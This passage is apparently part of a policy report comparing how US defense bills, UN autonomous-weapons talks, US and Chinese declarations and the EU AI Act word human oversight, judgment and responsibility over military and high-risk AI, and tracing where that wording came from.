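The committee's text is clearest about who oversees a weapon, naming commanders and operators. Kelly's bill would have the military train them and regularly test whether they can still identify targets by hand. It also improves on the directive in what it would let them see, since it asks for information about a weapon's "decision logic" as well as its status. Operators would supervise during the mission and could stop an attack, but Kelly's wording makes both depend on the weapon's design.

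The committee did not say how long operators have. The features Liang lists include no minimum time, such as the 5 seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed. Only the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, by Senator Adam Schiff of California, addresses the subject directly. Under Schiff's bill, tests "may" cover whether operators have "enough time to exercise judgment" and can reject the machine's suggestions, so the Pentagon could skip this.

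The record-keeping rule could partly fill the gap. Kelly wants logs of target data and operator actions detailed enough for a review after an attack. Investigators could use them to work out how many seconds a supervisor spent on each target and whether the supervisor ever refused one. That would be the first solid evidence on rubber-stamping, but it would come only after an attack, and Congress would get the repository's findings in classified briefings.

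### What the other bills would require

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, took the strictest approach in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which she introduced on June 2. Her bill would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, with a short list of exceptions, mainly operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles by targeting equipment. The directive exempts a very similar list from senior review, but under her bill these would be almost the only autonomous weapons the military could have.

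Gillibrand also covered software that recommends targets. A senior official would have to approve it in writing, and a named person or chain of people would need the "practical ability" to pause or override it. The word "practical" is useful because it would rule out a stop button that nobody has time to press.

Schiff's bill would make one officer answerable for each engagement or class of engagements, and require that officer to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". Of these bills, its wording is the closest to OpenAI's contract. But the bill defines the officer as the highest-ranking one with command over the weapon, who may be too senior to consider individual shots. It would also revive the rule on lost communications that the Pentagon dropped in 2023 and extend it to autonomous weapons. An uncrewed weapon that lost contact could attack only targets that an operator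 had already selected.

Liang also mentions a proposal by Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, but names only the Coons-Reed and Kelly-Subramanyam bills as sources of the committee's text on autonomous weapons. NOTUS reports that Gillibrand was also behind some of the bill's provisions.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter text in early June by 44 votes to 12. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate bill. The text leaves the substance to the Pentagon but asks for a wider scope. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the revised directive would have to cover mission planning and target selection, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called a "big change". Coons and Reed cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons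 but exempt autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so a lawyer could argue that targeting software falls outside their rules.

In July, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett offered a stricter House bill, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), which would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses. It is the only one of these proposals that would write "human-in-the-loop" into law, but the "or" would let the military comply by keeping a person on the loop, who oversees the weapon without approving each shot. Missile defense would be exempt, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

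| Text | Who oversees? | When? | With what power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | Commanders and operators | While the weapon operates | Intervene, end the attack or take manual control |
| Coons and Reed | Personnel who "consistently monitor" the weapon | While the weapon is deployed | Disengage or deactivate a weapon that misbehaves |
| Kelly and Subramanyam | Trained commanders and operators | During the mission, where the design suits it | Intervene or end the attack, where the design suits it |
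| Gillibrand | A named person or chain of people | Before deployment and during use | Pause, override or shut down |
| Schiff | The highest-ranking officer in command of the weapon | Before the attack, and again before any new target | Discretion, judgment and control over the use of force |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Each named commander or operator | At any decision to use the weapon to kill | Authorize, supervise and terminate |
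| House committee | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon | Left to the Pentagon |

These texts would treat the same drone very differently. Suppose a drone flies behind enemy lines to hunt trucks, loses contact because of jamming, and chooses its own targets. The current directive allows this after two senior reviews. Gillibrand would ban the drone. Schiff would let it fly on but attack only trucks an operator had picked beforehand.

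Under Kelly's bill, the Pentagon could argue that supervision does not suit the design, although the head of the testing office would still have to certify the weapon. Coons and Reed would prohibit it because nobody is monitoring it, unless the defense secretary finds an unmonitored weapon "safer and more reliable" than supervised alternatives and notifies Congress, and no defense committee objects within 30 days. This exception resembles Amodei's argument about reliability, since both would lift the limit on autonomy once the machine performs well enough.

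The Beyer bill is stricter than its loose wording about oversight suggests. For the first five years, a commander or operator would have to check every target against a second source not generated entirely by AI. Nobody could do this for a drone out of contact. The check is easier to pass when the target is a building. The outdated data behind the strike on the Iranian girls' school could have served as the second source if people had compiled it.

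### Where the wording came from

Most of the language came from government. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the definition of an autonomous weapon and most of the review criteria come from the directive. The requirement that people be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system comes from the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. Coons, Reed and Kelly did not use "on the loop", "supervised autonomy" or "fully autonomous" in their bills, so the committee's main sources lack the phrases that startups and labs use most.

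Congress took up the advocates' subject more readily than their wording. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asked both committees to ensure that service members hold "final decision-making authority" over lethal autonomous weapons, citing similar remarks by Vice President JD Vance. The Senate committee chose "responsibility". The difference is large, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having decided on any particular target. The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* described Schiff's bill as an effort to keep weapons under "meaningful human control", the campaigners' standard, though Schiff uses a different phrase for the commander's duty.

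"Ultimate human responsibility" is the only phrase that may have come from a company. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement in February, more than three months before Kelly's bill, its chief executive, Sam Altman, listed human responsibility for the use of force among the company's principles. The wording is close, but Kelly defined the term in detail and Altman did not. Countries in the UN talks on autonomous weapons had also agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for using them, and militaries have always held commanders responsible. The timing and, in part, the wording are consistent with company influence, but there is no known channel for it, and the other explanations for the phrase are strong.

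Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the choice of topics. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) ties the Senate provisions to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Liang lists the dispute among the causes of the Senate's unease, along with Hegseth's "any lawful use" order and Trump's order to rewrite the directive. The Senate bill restricts both uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. It also bars AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but the dispute does not explain that ban, which members of both parties had sought in 2023.

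The proposals' wording is again closest to Amodei's on surveillance. Coons and Reed would require a warrant to track people in the United States "regardless of the origin of the data used", which covers Amodei's example of purchased data, and Gillibrand and Schiff both refer to commercially available data. Lawmakers had already objected to such purchases, so Amodei may have had little influence on this wording. The Coons-Reed ban also exempts activities that comply with "applicable provisions of law", which makes it close to the lawful-use standard that Anthropic rejected.

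Neither Liang nor NOTUS reports that any company endorsed or opposed the text. Because the Senate committee worked in private, outsiders cannot tell whether companies commented on drafts. On this evidence, the Anthropic dispute probably helped put autonomous weapons on the committee's agenda, while the Pentagon's policy supplied most of the standard.

### Flexible or undefined

NOTUS criticized the Senate text for not detailing what human judgment would look like. The bill would prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Pentagon would still decide what is appropriate. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) includes a more hopeful reading, that Kelly's amendment would effectively override Trump's rewrite of the directive by keeping people in the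 "kill chain". That seems too strong. If the bill passed, it would be a gain that officials could no longer delete the words "human judgment" from policy, but they could still interpret them loosely.

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, argued for flexibility, telling NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months and that the rules must take account of what adversaries do. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 directive, said its drafters wrote it to adapt to new technology. Their concern is reasonable for technical details. A law that specified today's sensors or a fixed number of drones per operator would become outdated, and a single minimum time might be too long for stopping a missile and too short for choosing a building to bomb.

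But Congress writes a defense bill every year, so it could correct a bad number in the next one. It could also leave the numbers out of the law and require the military to report them. For each weapon, for example, the military could have to state how many targets one supervisor handles, how many seconds the supervisor has for each target, and what the supervisor can still stop after launch. The Pentagon would keep its flexibility, and Congress would learn what "appropriate" meant in practice. Schiff's optional test of operators' time is a step toward such reporting.

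### Where the bill stands

The Senate voted 50 to 46 on July 14 to open debate on the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. A new motion followed on July 27, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In September the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described the bill as "almost done", but in October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to include AI guardrails. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the House text and floor action but no version negotiated with the Senate. As of early December 2026, nobody outside the negotiations can tell which provisions on human judgment will survive.

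Negotiators could combine the Senate committee's list of required features with the House committee's extension to planning and targeting software, which would cover more of the decisions that lead to a strike than either text does alone. If they adopt the House approach alone, the Pentagon's revised directive, which is still unpublished, would define human judgment.

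## "Responsible" military AI and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Senate committee wrote "responsibility" into its bill where an advocacy group had asked for "final decision-making authority". Diplomats have argued over a similar choice of words since 2013. Campaigners and many states want a treaty that keeps weapons under meaningful human control, while the United States has preferred voluntary pledges about "responsible" military AI. The talks are a useful comparison because governments and campaigners supplied most of this language and companies very little. If official wording shifts as much here as it does where companies have products to sell, company language can't fully explain the shifts.

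### How "meaningful human control" reached the UN

In early 2013, British ministers assured Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. In a June debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister explained that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters". By that loose standard, a gun that picks its own targets for hours is under human control if a person set its limits beforehand.

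Article 36, a small British campaign group, added the word "meaningful" to "human control". Its *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy, called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Article 36 (2015) told members of Parliament that control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

The group also took the phrase to Geneva, where states meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked what would count as meaningful human control over individual attacks. At their meeting that November, the delegates agreed to begin talks on autonomous weapons in 2014.

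*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament institute, observed that people who took up the phrase "meaningful human control" often left off its ending, "over individual attacks". The shorter phrase left open whether a person had to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The difference is large for a gun like the Phalanx, because a captain who switches it to automatic mode controls the weapon but nobody controls each shot.

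The evidence of influence is stronger for Article 36 than for any company discussed so far. It used the phrase early, delegates adopted it, the memorandum is a known route by which it could have reached them, and the UN researchers credited Article 36 with the concept. But this is influence over vocabulary, and thirteen years later there is still no treaty.

### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

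American diplomats set out their objection most fully in a 2018 working paper for the talks. They argued that the important question is whether a weapon carries out its users' intentions, and that more control doesn't always help with that. An operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, approving each suggested strike by reflex. Article 36 described nearly the same operator to members of Parliament. Both sides worried about automation bias, but the Americans thought the word "judgment" ruled it out, while Article 36 thought "control" did.

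The United States also fears that states would read "control" as a duty to stay in contact with a weapon throughout an attack. Such a duty would prohibit "fire and forget" missiles, which armed forces have used for decades and some of which are more accurate than weapons a person steers. It also doubts that one standard could suit both the defense of a ship under missile attack and a raid on a city.

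These are good arguments against a rule of continuous control, but supporters of a treaty need not demand one. Article 36 was flexible even about the wording. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control*, one of the group's papers listed "appropriate" and "human judgement" among the terms for the same or similar concepts. The harder disagreement is over who decides whether the human role is good enough. American policy lets the Pentagon decide what is "appropriate", while a treaty would at least let other states dispute its answer. The word "meaningful" would help them only if the treaty listed what meaningful control requires.

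### How the Pentagon came to say "responsible"

Technology executives helped bring the word "responsible" into American military policy. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, spent more than a year drafting ethical principles for military AI. In October 2019 it proposed that the Pentagon's AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The board defined "responsible" to mean that people should exercise appropriate levels of judgment and answer for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems.

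The Pentagon adopted all five principles in February 2020, with edits. It removed "outcomes" from the "responsible" principle, which still makes personnel responsible for using a system but no longer explicitly for what the system does. The board's "governable" principle had provided for "human or automated" shutdown of a system that behaved in unintended ways. The Pentagon's version calls only for the ability to disengage or deactivate it.

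A board of advisers is one of the most direct channels from industry to policy, and companies such as Google and Microsoft had published principles for their own AI in 2018, so the label "responsible" may come partly from them. The standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgment came from the Pentagon, whose directive had used the phrase since 2012, and the board repeated it. Officials later built a program around the label, with a 2021 memorandum on carrying out responsible AI and then a strategy that the Department of the Air Force describes as guided by the ethical principles.

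### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The declaration is not legally binding. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to review weapons for legality, test them, train their users and be able to switch off a system that shows unintended behavior.

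The February version of the State Department's declaration on military AI called on military personnel to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", and on states to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. When the department reissued the declaration that November with other governments' support, it asked only for "appropriate care" and dropped the nuclear commitment. More than 50 states eventually endorsed the revised version.

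Support for the declarations from the REAIM summits fell in 2026. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a short call to action in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number, this time without China, accepted a longer blueprint that included human control over nuclear decisions. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

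According to Geopolitechs, Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang thought China objected to vague principles such as "responsible use" and to rules that might lock in the lead of countries that developed military AI early. In Jin's view, both governments also doubted that anyone could verify compliance. At the same summit, the Chinese delegate, Li Chijiang, called for weapons to always remain under human control.

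China's position restricts little, though it sounds stricter than the American one, because China defines autonomous weapons so narrowly. Breaking Defense reported that Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and "cannot be terminated" once released. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so a state can support a ban on them while building nearly everything the campaigners are worried about.

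### What Hegseth made of "responsible AI"

Hegseth's strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026 has a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI' at the DoW - Out with Utopian Idealism ...". The memorandum uses the phrase "Responsible AI" only in that heading. In the section, Hegseth rejects diversity programs and "social ideology", forbids models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and orders the "any lawful use" contract language that Anthropic later refused. He also tells the chief digital and AI office to set benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days and to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line. The text does not mention human judgment, human control or the five principles of 2020.

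In the strategy, Hegseth orders the removal of "blockers" to such things as data sharing, contracting, and testing and certification. Defense One (2026) read the strategy as listing "responsible AI" and ethics among those blockers, which goes a little beyond the text. The mention of testing is worrying on its own, since officials could speed testing up by doing less of it, and testing is how the Pentagon would find out whether a supervisor can keep up with a weapon. Hegseth also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Read literally, that could include the Pentagon's own policies on autonomous weapons, although the directive lets only the Deputy Secretary waive its senior reviews.

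He defined responsible AI in a speech at SpaceX that month. Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that it would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities", employed securely and within the law. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he added, rejecting one of the five principles by name. The new definition also has no equivalent of the traceable or governable principles, and it doesn't require the person using the system to exercise judgment.

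The older commitments may still hold. The directive still requires human judgment over the use of force, and in October a congressional watchdog was still comparing Pentagon projects with the department's AI guidelines. The change is more likely to affect everyday decisions. An official deciding whether a targeting tool is "responsible" can now check only whether it is accurate, secure and legal, without asking what its operator can see or stop.

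Part of the new wording may have come from Elon Musk's AI firm, xAI. Musk had described the firm's aim as "truth-seeking" since 2023. The firm also had ties to the Pentagon, since Hegseth thanked Musk in the same speech and announced that xAI's Grok was joining the Pentagon's platform. But President Trump had already ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy "truth-seeking" AI, as part of a campaign against what he called "woke AI", and that order would explain the definition without Musk's influence. Neither Musk's language nor the order explains the missing reference to human judgment.

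### The standards side by side

| Who | Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Pentagon policy |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Government policy |
| NATO, 2021 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" | All military AI | Pledge by allies |
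| 42 states, 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Lethal autonomous weapons | Draft they want to negotiate from |
| Article 36, 2013 | "meaningful human control" | Individual attacks | Proposed legal duty |

The British wording dates from a 2022 policy annex. "Involvement" is weaker than the "control" ministers had promised in 2013, but little changed in practice, because the annex accepts that people can exercise control by setting a system's operating limits, and the minister had already justified automatic defenses that way. In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, members of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the government's acceptance that some weapons would be unacceptable but complained of a lack of detail.

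NATO's principles followed the Pentagon's by less than two years and repeat much of their language. NATO's sentence on responsibility refers to humans, but its sentence on judgment does not.

In September 2025 Brazil read out a joint statement in which the 42 states called the draft before the UN expert group a good enough basis for negotiations. They set no separate standard of their own. The draft's phrase combines the American noun with the campaigners' noun and adds an adjective much like Britain's, so each camp could find its own word in it. But "context-appropriate" now replaces "meaningful" as the adjective that sets the standard, and nobody has agreed on which contexts call for what.

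None of these phrases specifies how long a person has to decide or what that person can see. Of the five oversight questions, the one they all come closest to answering is who is in charge.

### The November 2026 review conference

On October 29, 2026, 163 countries backed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Campaigners cannot use that support in Geneva, where the 128 parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus and any one government can block a decision. The parties began a review conference there on November 16, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

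Magnus Løvold, who favors a treaty and writes a newsletter on the talks, followed the mandate through its drafts. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, it shrank in this order:

1. A proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 had the support of a clear majority early in the week.
2. By Thursday evening delegates had bracketed its main parts, the usual sign of a dispute, and somebody had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
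3. On Friday afternoon the text became a "framework protocol", mostly to "specify" and "codify" existing law.
4. During the night the protocol turned into "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the offer was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had vanished.

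Delegates accepted that last version. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia had argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward".

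"Elaborate" may be the least damaging of these changes. The UN General Assembly used the same verb in 2019 when, on a Russian proposal, it set up a committee to draft a cybercrime convention, which it adopted in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention, while the expert group's mandate specifies only an instrument, so the loss of "protocol" and of "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more. The expert group's mandate also leaves the group to choose between "control" and "judgment."

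The International Committee of the Red Cross kept using the campaigners' phrase, on the third day in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) and afterwards in a statement regretting that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one. Neither JURIST nor Løvold reports any company involvement, so this episode is evidence that governments can weaken a standard without help from companies.

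### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Two days before the Geneva conference ended, Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI to the broadcaster CNBC, using the administration's term "SI", for super intelligence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him giving what amount to three different standards:

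- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

If a general orders an offensive and sends drones that choose their own targets, the general meets the last standard, because a human launched the operation. Whether the drones break the middle standard depends on what counts as a major action. They break the first unless approving the offensive counts as involvement in every strike. A military would have to change almost nothing to meet the last standard, because generals and presidents already launch the major operations.

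Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports only Xi's remark that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". It does not tie the remark to military decisions or say that Trump accepted it. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne quotes any written text of the agreement Bessent described. Euronews' headline on the day of the meeting, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), hardly suggests a shared rule.

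An earlier understanding between the two governments did appear in an official statement. After Joe Biden met Xi in Peru in November 2024, the White House said both leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). That understanding covers one kind of decision, and it is clear what would violate it. Bessent's version is much broader, but it exists in three different wordings, so it would be hard to hold either side to it.

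### Did "responsible use" lower the standard?

People who think the word "responsible" weakened commitments to human control can point to the Political Declaration, which lost its references to human judgment and nuclear control while the United States was gathering support for it. The word makes this easier because someone can be responsible for an attack without having the power to stop it. Officials can also switch between two meanings, since a responsible military may be a careful one or merely an accountable one. Hegseth gave the word a third meaning in a speech.

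One argument for "responsible use" is that the United States had never accepted "meaningful human control", so the alternative to a loose declaration was probably no declaration. The looser term also covers more technology. The Political Declaration's promises on testing, training and legal review apply to all military AI, including software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not normally cover. For a time, the term also had the support of both the United States and China, which backed the 2023 call to action. The Geneva talks have not won both countries' support for any binding text.

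Both arguments are partly right. For the United States, "responsible" did not replace a stricter international promise, and until 2026 it added to a directive that required human judgment. For countries with no such directive, the edit to the declaration removed the only phrase that would have called for human judgment from them. Agreement did increase, but only briefly. By February 2026 neither the United States nor China would sign even a non-binding text, which weakens the claim that softer wording keeps the major military powers in the talks.

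## "Responsible AI" and the human oversight rule in the EU AI Act

Technology companies were promising "responsible AI" to civilian customers before the Pentagon adopted the word in 2020. BRAID's *Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a study of the field, dates the label to 2017 and calls it a "reassuring-sounding banner" for research at AI companies and large consulting firms. The European Union is a good place to study the label's effect on law because officials there turned similar principles into binding rules and published their drafts. The resulting AI Act includes an article on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers.

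### What 24 companies promised and did

The most detailed study of the companies' promises, *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021), covers 24 companies that build their own AI and had either published principles or joined the Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2016 by large technology companies. Nineteen had principles of their own. All 19 promised fairness, 18 transparency, 17 safety or security, 13 privacy and 13 accountability. By de Laat's count, only Google, Telefónica, Philips and Element AI promised that people would control or supervise the AI. The companies' principles are therefore an unlikely source for Europe's oversight rule.

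Of the 24 companies that had published principles, 14 had announced no internal steps to govern responsible AI, and half had produced no training material or software for it. Google, Microsoft and IBM did far more. They released free tools that test a model for bias or help explain its predictions, so de Laat rejects the charge that these three were merely "ethics washing", or putting on a show of ethics to keep regulation away. But he had to rely on what companies published, so he could not tell whether any ethics board had ever changed or stopped a product.

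Explanation tools may not help an overseer much either. De Laat cites research showing that engineers mostly used them to check their own models, while the people affected by a decision seldom saw an explanation. In another study he cites, most data scientists misunderstood the tools, and then either trusted them too readily or avoided them. An overseer who has an explanation can therefore still suffer from automation bias.

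Ten of the companies had taken a position on government regulation, and most of them wanted some. Microsoft changed its mind first, calling in mid-2018 for a law on facial recognition. Google was the last of the large American companies to change its mind, in early 2020. Amazon suggested in 2019 that a person should review the results when police use facial recognition. The German software company SAP at first opposed a special law, arguing in 2018 that existing rules were enough. One of its reports recommended a code of conduct that could "serve as a market-driven alternative to AI-specific regulation".

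De Laat concludes that the companies' principles did not delay or soften regulation, because governments and campaigners kept pressing for it. He is probably right about delay. Softening is harder to judge, since several companies that accepted regulation also asked for lighter forms of it, such as industry standards and "sandboxes" where companies can test products while a regulator watches.

### "Hedging" with agreeable words

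*Strategising imaginaries* (Mao, Richter and Katzenbach, 2025) examines documents that companies in China, Germany and the United States published from 2017 to 2023. An "imaginary" is a shared picture of the future that a technology ought to bring. The paper describes "Responsible AI", "Trustworthy AI" and "AI for Good" as "hedging" imaginaries, which companies used to get along in different political systems and to handle regulatory pressure in their own interest.

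The term suggests a comparison with finance, where a hedge limits an investor's losses whichever way the price moves. A company that has promised responsible AI can tell a government planning a strict law that it shares the government's aims, and tell a government planning no law that the company's own principles are sufficient. It can use the same wording with both, and neither is likely to oppose responsible AI.

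Companies spread these labels by publishing them and by building networks with other organizations. *Strategising Imaginaries of AI Governance* (2024), the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's earlier summary of the research, describes the labels as both a response to regulators and a way to promote the companies' own policy recommendations. The influence test is hard to apply to a phrase that does both, because if the phrase appears in a law, officials may have copied companies or companies may have anticipated officials. Corporate documents are also better evidence of what companies attempted than of what officials did as a result.

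### The expert group and its missing red lines

In mid-2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI. They presented their ethics guidelines on April 8, 2019. The Commission describes the guidelines as setting seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One of them is human agency and oversight, which most companies had left out.

The experts used the vocabulary of loops and added a level, the human in command. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes this person as the final authority over an AI system, even one that runs by itself. The commander in Horowitz's operational loop has a similar role.

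Of the 52 experts, 23 came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 counting lobbying associations, according to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. Only four were experts in ethics. One of them, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand and control.

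According to Metzinger, the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed, and many industry representatives then insisted on deleting "red lines" as well. AlgorithmWatch confirms that both expressions are missing from the final text, which refers to "concerns" and "tensions" for developers to weigh. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on draft text that was not used, shared his disappointment. On his blog, Häggström approvingly quoted Metzinger's claim that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time".

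Others in the group saw it differently. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) quotes the industry association's director-general, who had helped lead work on the guidelines' assessment list, calling the result a "breakthrough" because such a diverse group had produced it. Metzinger was less bitter than his slides suggest. In the op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but the best in the world on the subject.

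This is good evidence that companies changed a text. They had representatives in the group, a participant described what they asked for, and the group deleted the words. But the text was voluntary, and one of Metzinger's red lines returned two years later. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its list of prohibited practices included social scoring. It did not include autonomous weapons, because the Act excludes military AI.

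The expert group's influence on the Commission was limited in other ways too. After the Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, the group's ethics experts complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article in Tagesspiegel Background, that the White Paper left out crucial issues and mostly ignored their detailed proposals.

### When the same words stopped meaning the same thing

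In *Talking Past Each Other?*, a 2024 FAccT conference paper, Evers examined whether the Commission, Google and Microsoft meant the same things when they used the same words about ethical AI from 2017 to mid-2023. While the rules were voluntary, their words matched closely and their meanings seemed to. All three treated unfairness mainly as a technical problem of biased data. On transparency, Google and Microsoft wrote so abstractly that a reader could not tell whether they agreed with the Commission's more detailed demands. The Commission saw voluntary principles as a step toward law, whereas the companies considered them sufficient, a difference that mattered later.

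The companies' language became specific once a binding law was likely. The Commission's 2021 draft would have let regulators see a company's training data and, in some cases, its source code. Google and Microsoft objected, citing security, privacy and trade secrets. The draft also required training data to be "free of errors and complete". Google said this "demands a level of perfection that is not technically feasible". Both companies wanted rules that specified outcomes and let each firm choose how to achieve them.

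Google's objection to the data requirement was reasonable, because nobody can find every mistake in a large dataset. The final Act requires data to be error-free and complete only as far as possible. The companies objected before the text changed, it changed in the direction they wanted, and the public consultation was a known channel. But any statistician would have raised the same objection, so this case fails the last of the four checks, ruling out other explanations.

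Evers thinks the Commission may also have influenced the companies, helping to persuade Google and Microsoft that regulation should be proportionate to risk, a view both endorsed in their replies to the White Paper. The study covers only two companies, and one researcher chose and interpreted the passages, so it is better evidence of how these firms' language changed than of what the industry as a whole thought.

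The consultation replies quoted by Evers are not about the oversight rule, but the rule's wording did change between the 2021 draft and the final law. Under the draft, overseers were to understand a system's capacities and limitations fully and be able to deal with signs of trouble as soon as possible. Under the final version, they are to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", and the reference to speed is gone. Legislators also tightened the rule by adding that a stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state".

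Neither Evers nor *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal study of the rule by Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), ties any of these edits to a company. Laux and Ruschemeier traced the most unusual part of the rule, its mention of automation bias, to the Commission's 2021 draft. A European Parliament opinion discussed the problem in more detail, warning that people may trust AI more than their own judgment and that a human in the loop is "not feasible in all cases". Based on the available record, officials and experts supplied the rule's main ideas. Companies may have influenced its wording, but this has not been proven.

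### Article 14 and the five questions

The oversight rule, Article 14, requires companies that develop high-risk systems (providers) to design each system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems (deployers) to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. General-purpose models, such as those of frontier labs, come under separate rules and a code of practice.

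The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, has no loop terms, but part of it closely follows the expert group's idea of a human in command. The group wanted such a person to be able to decide not to use a system in a particular situation and to override its decisions. Article 14 includes both powers. The rest can be set against the five oversight questions:

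| Question | What Article 14 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees? | People whom the deployer assigns, and two of them to confirm a match from remote biometric identification | Whether police and border agencies must follow the two-person rule, since EU or national law can exempt them |
| When? | While the system is in use | Whether they approve each output or only monitor |
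| What can they see? | Enough to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output | How much is "appropriate and proportionate" |
| How long do they have? | Nothing specific | Any minimum time |
| What can they stop? | They can disregard or reverse an output, or halt the system | What happens to people already harmed by an output |

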